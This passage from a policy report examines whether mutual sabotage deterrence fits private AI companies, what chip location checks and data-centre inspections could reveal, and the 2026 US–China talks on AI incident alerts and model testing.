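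The model fits private companies less well. In the model, a target that is caught arming gains nothing from having armed, but an AI company can earn money from the same chips and AI models that might shift the balance of power. If those earnings cover its costs, even near-certain detection may not deter the company, unless sabotage would destroy more than it hopes to earn. The company's government might restrain it, but MIRI suggests that a government may let its companies race ahead for fear of losing. Delaney expects the American government to take more control if China begins attacking. The model would then fit better, but only after deterrence had failed.

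A strike could also make later work harder to observe, as it did in Iran. An AI company that lost a data centre to an attack would probably spread its remaining work over smaller sites and disclose less about them.

### What inspections and chip tracking could reveal

Hendrycks and Khoja list location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres among the measures states could adopt, and call early work on them promising. A chip could prove roughly where it is by quickly answering a signal from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent is at most 1,000 kilometres away, too close to be in mainland China. The check works only if owners cannot tamper with the chip, and it would not cover chips made without this feature.

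| Measure | What it could show | What it could miss | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where the chips are | What they are computing | Targets for an attack |
| Inspections of data centres | Number of chips, power use and perhaps the type of work | Undeclared sites and new research methods | Models, customers' data and weak points in power or cooling |
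| Agreed disclosure of large training runs and test results | A laboratory's plans and its models' measured abilities | Smaller runs, later improvements and false reports | Commercial plans and the timing of new models |

None of these measures would directly show how large a shift in power to expect. Inspectors could learn the most about that from the models and research records, which are what a company most wants to protect.

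Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and safety is harsher for AI than for uranium. An inspector can weigh a container of uranium without taking any of it, but a trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the model. If the files leaked during an inspection, the inspection itself would shift the balance of power. Cryptographic methods might eventually let a company prove how it had used its chips without revealing the model, but both governments would have to trust the equipment that produced the proof.

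Delaney's list of policies a supporter of MAIM might favour includes a cruder way to improve visibility. The United States could choose not to give its laboratories the highest level of security, which would let other countries see more of their work. This would reassure China, but it would also make the models easier to steal, including for states and criminals that were not party to any agreement. A milder option is to disclose large training runs before they begin. A rival could compare such reports with power use and chip purchases, though it would still have to trust the company's account of what the model had learned.

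### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical practices instead of arms-control negotiations. They wanted both governments to send technical experts as well as senior officials, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled.

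In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*). The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

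The two governments announced an agreement a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which provide for talks on risks and benefits, and for a channel to report incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses the term AI. Neither passage mentions inspections, chip tracking or limits on development.

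On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He planned to advance the talks when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Shared test methods would help each government interpret the other's results only if companies disclosed them.

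Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will rush to adopt verification without a strong reason, and they think the threat of sabotage could be one. The talks of 2026 are slight evidence against this, since Mazarr saw no sign that either government was thinking in terms of sabotage. But an exchange of views and a telephone line require much less of a government than inspections of its companies' data centres, so threats might still matter for a stricter agreement.

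The alert channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would be less useful for judging a rival's progress, because the announced terms cover incidents, and a laboratory that automated its research as planned might have none to report. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.
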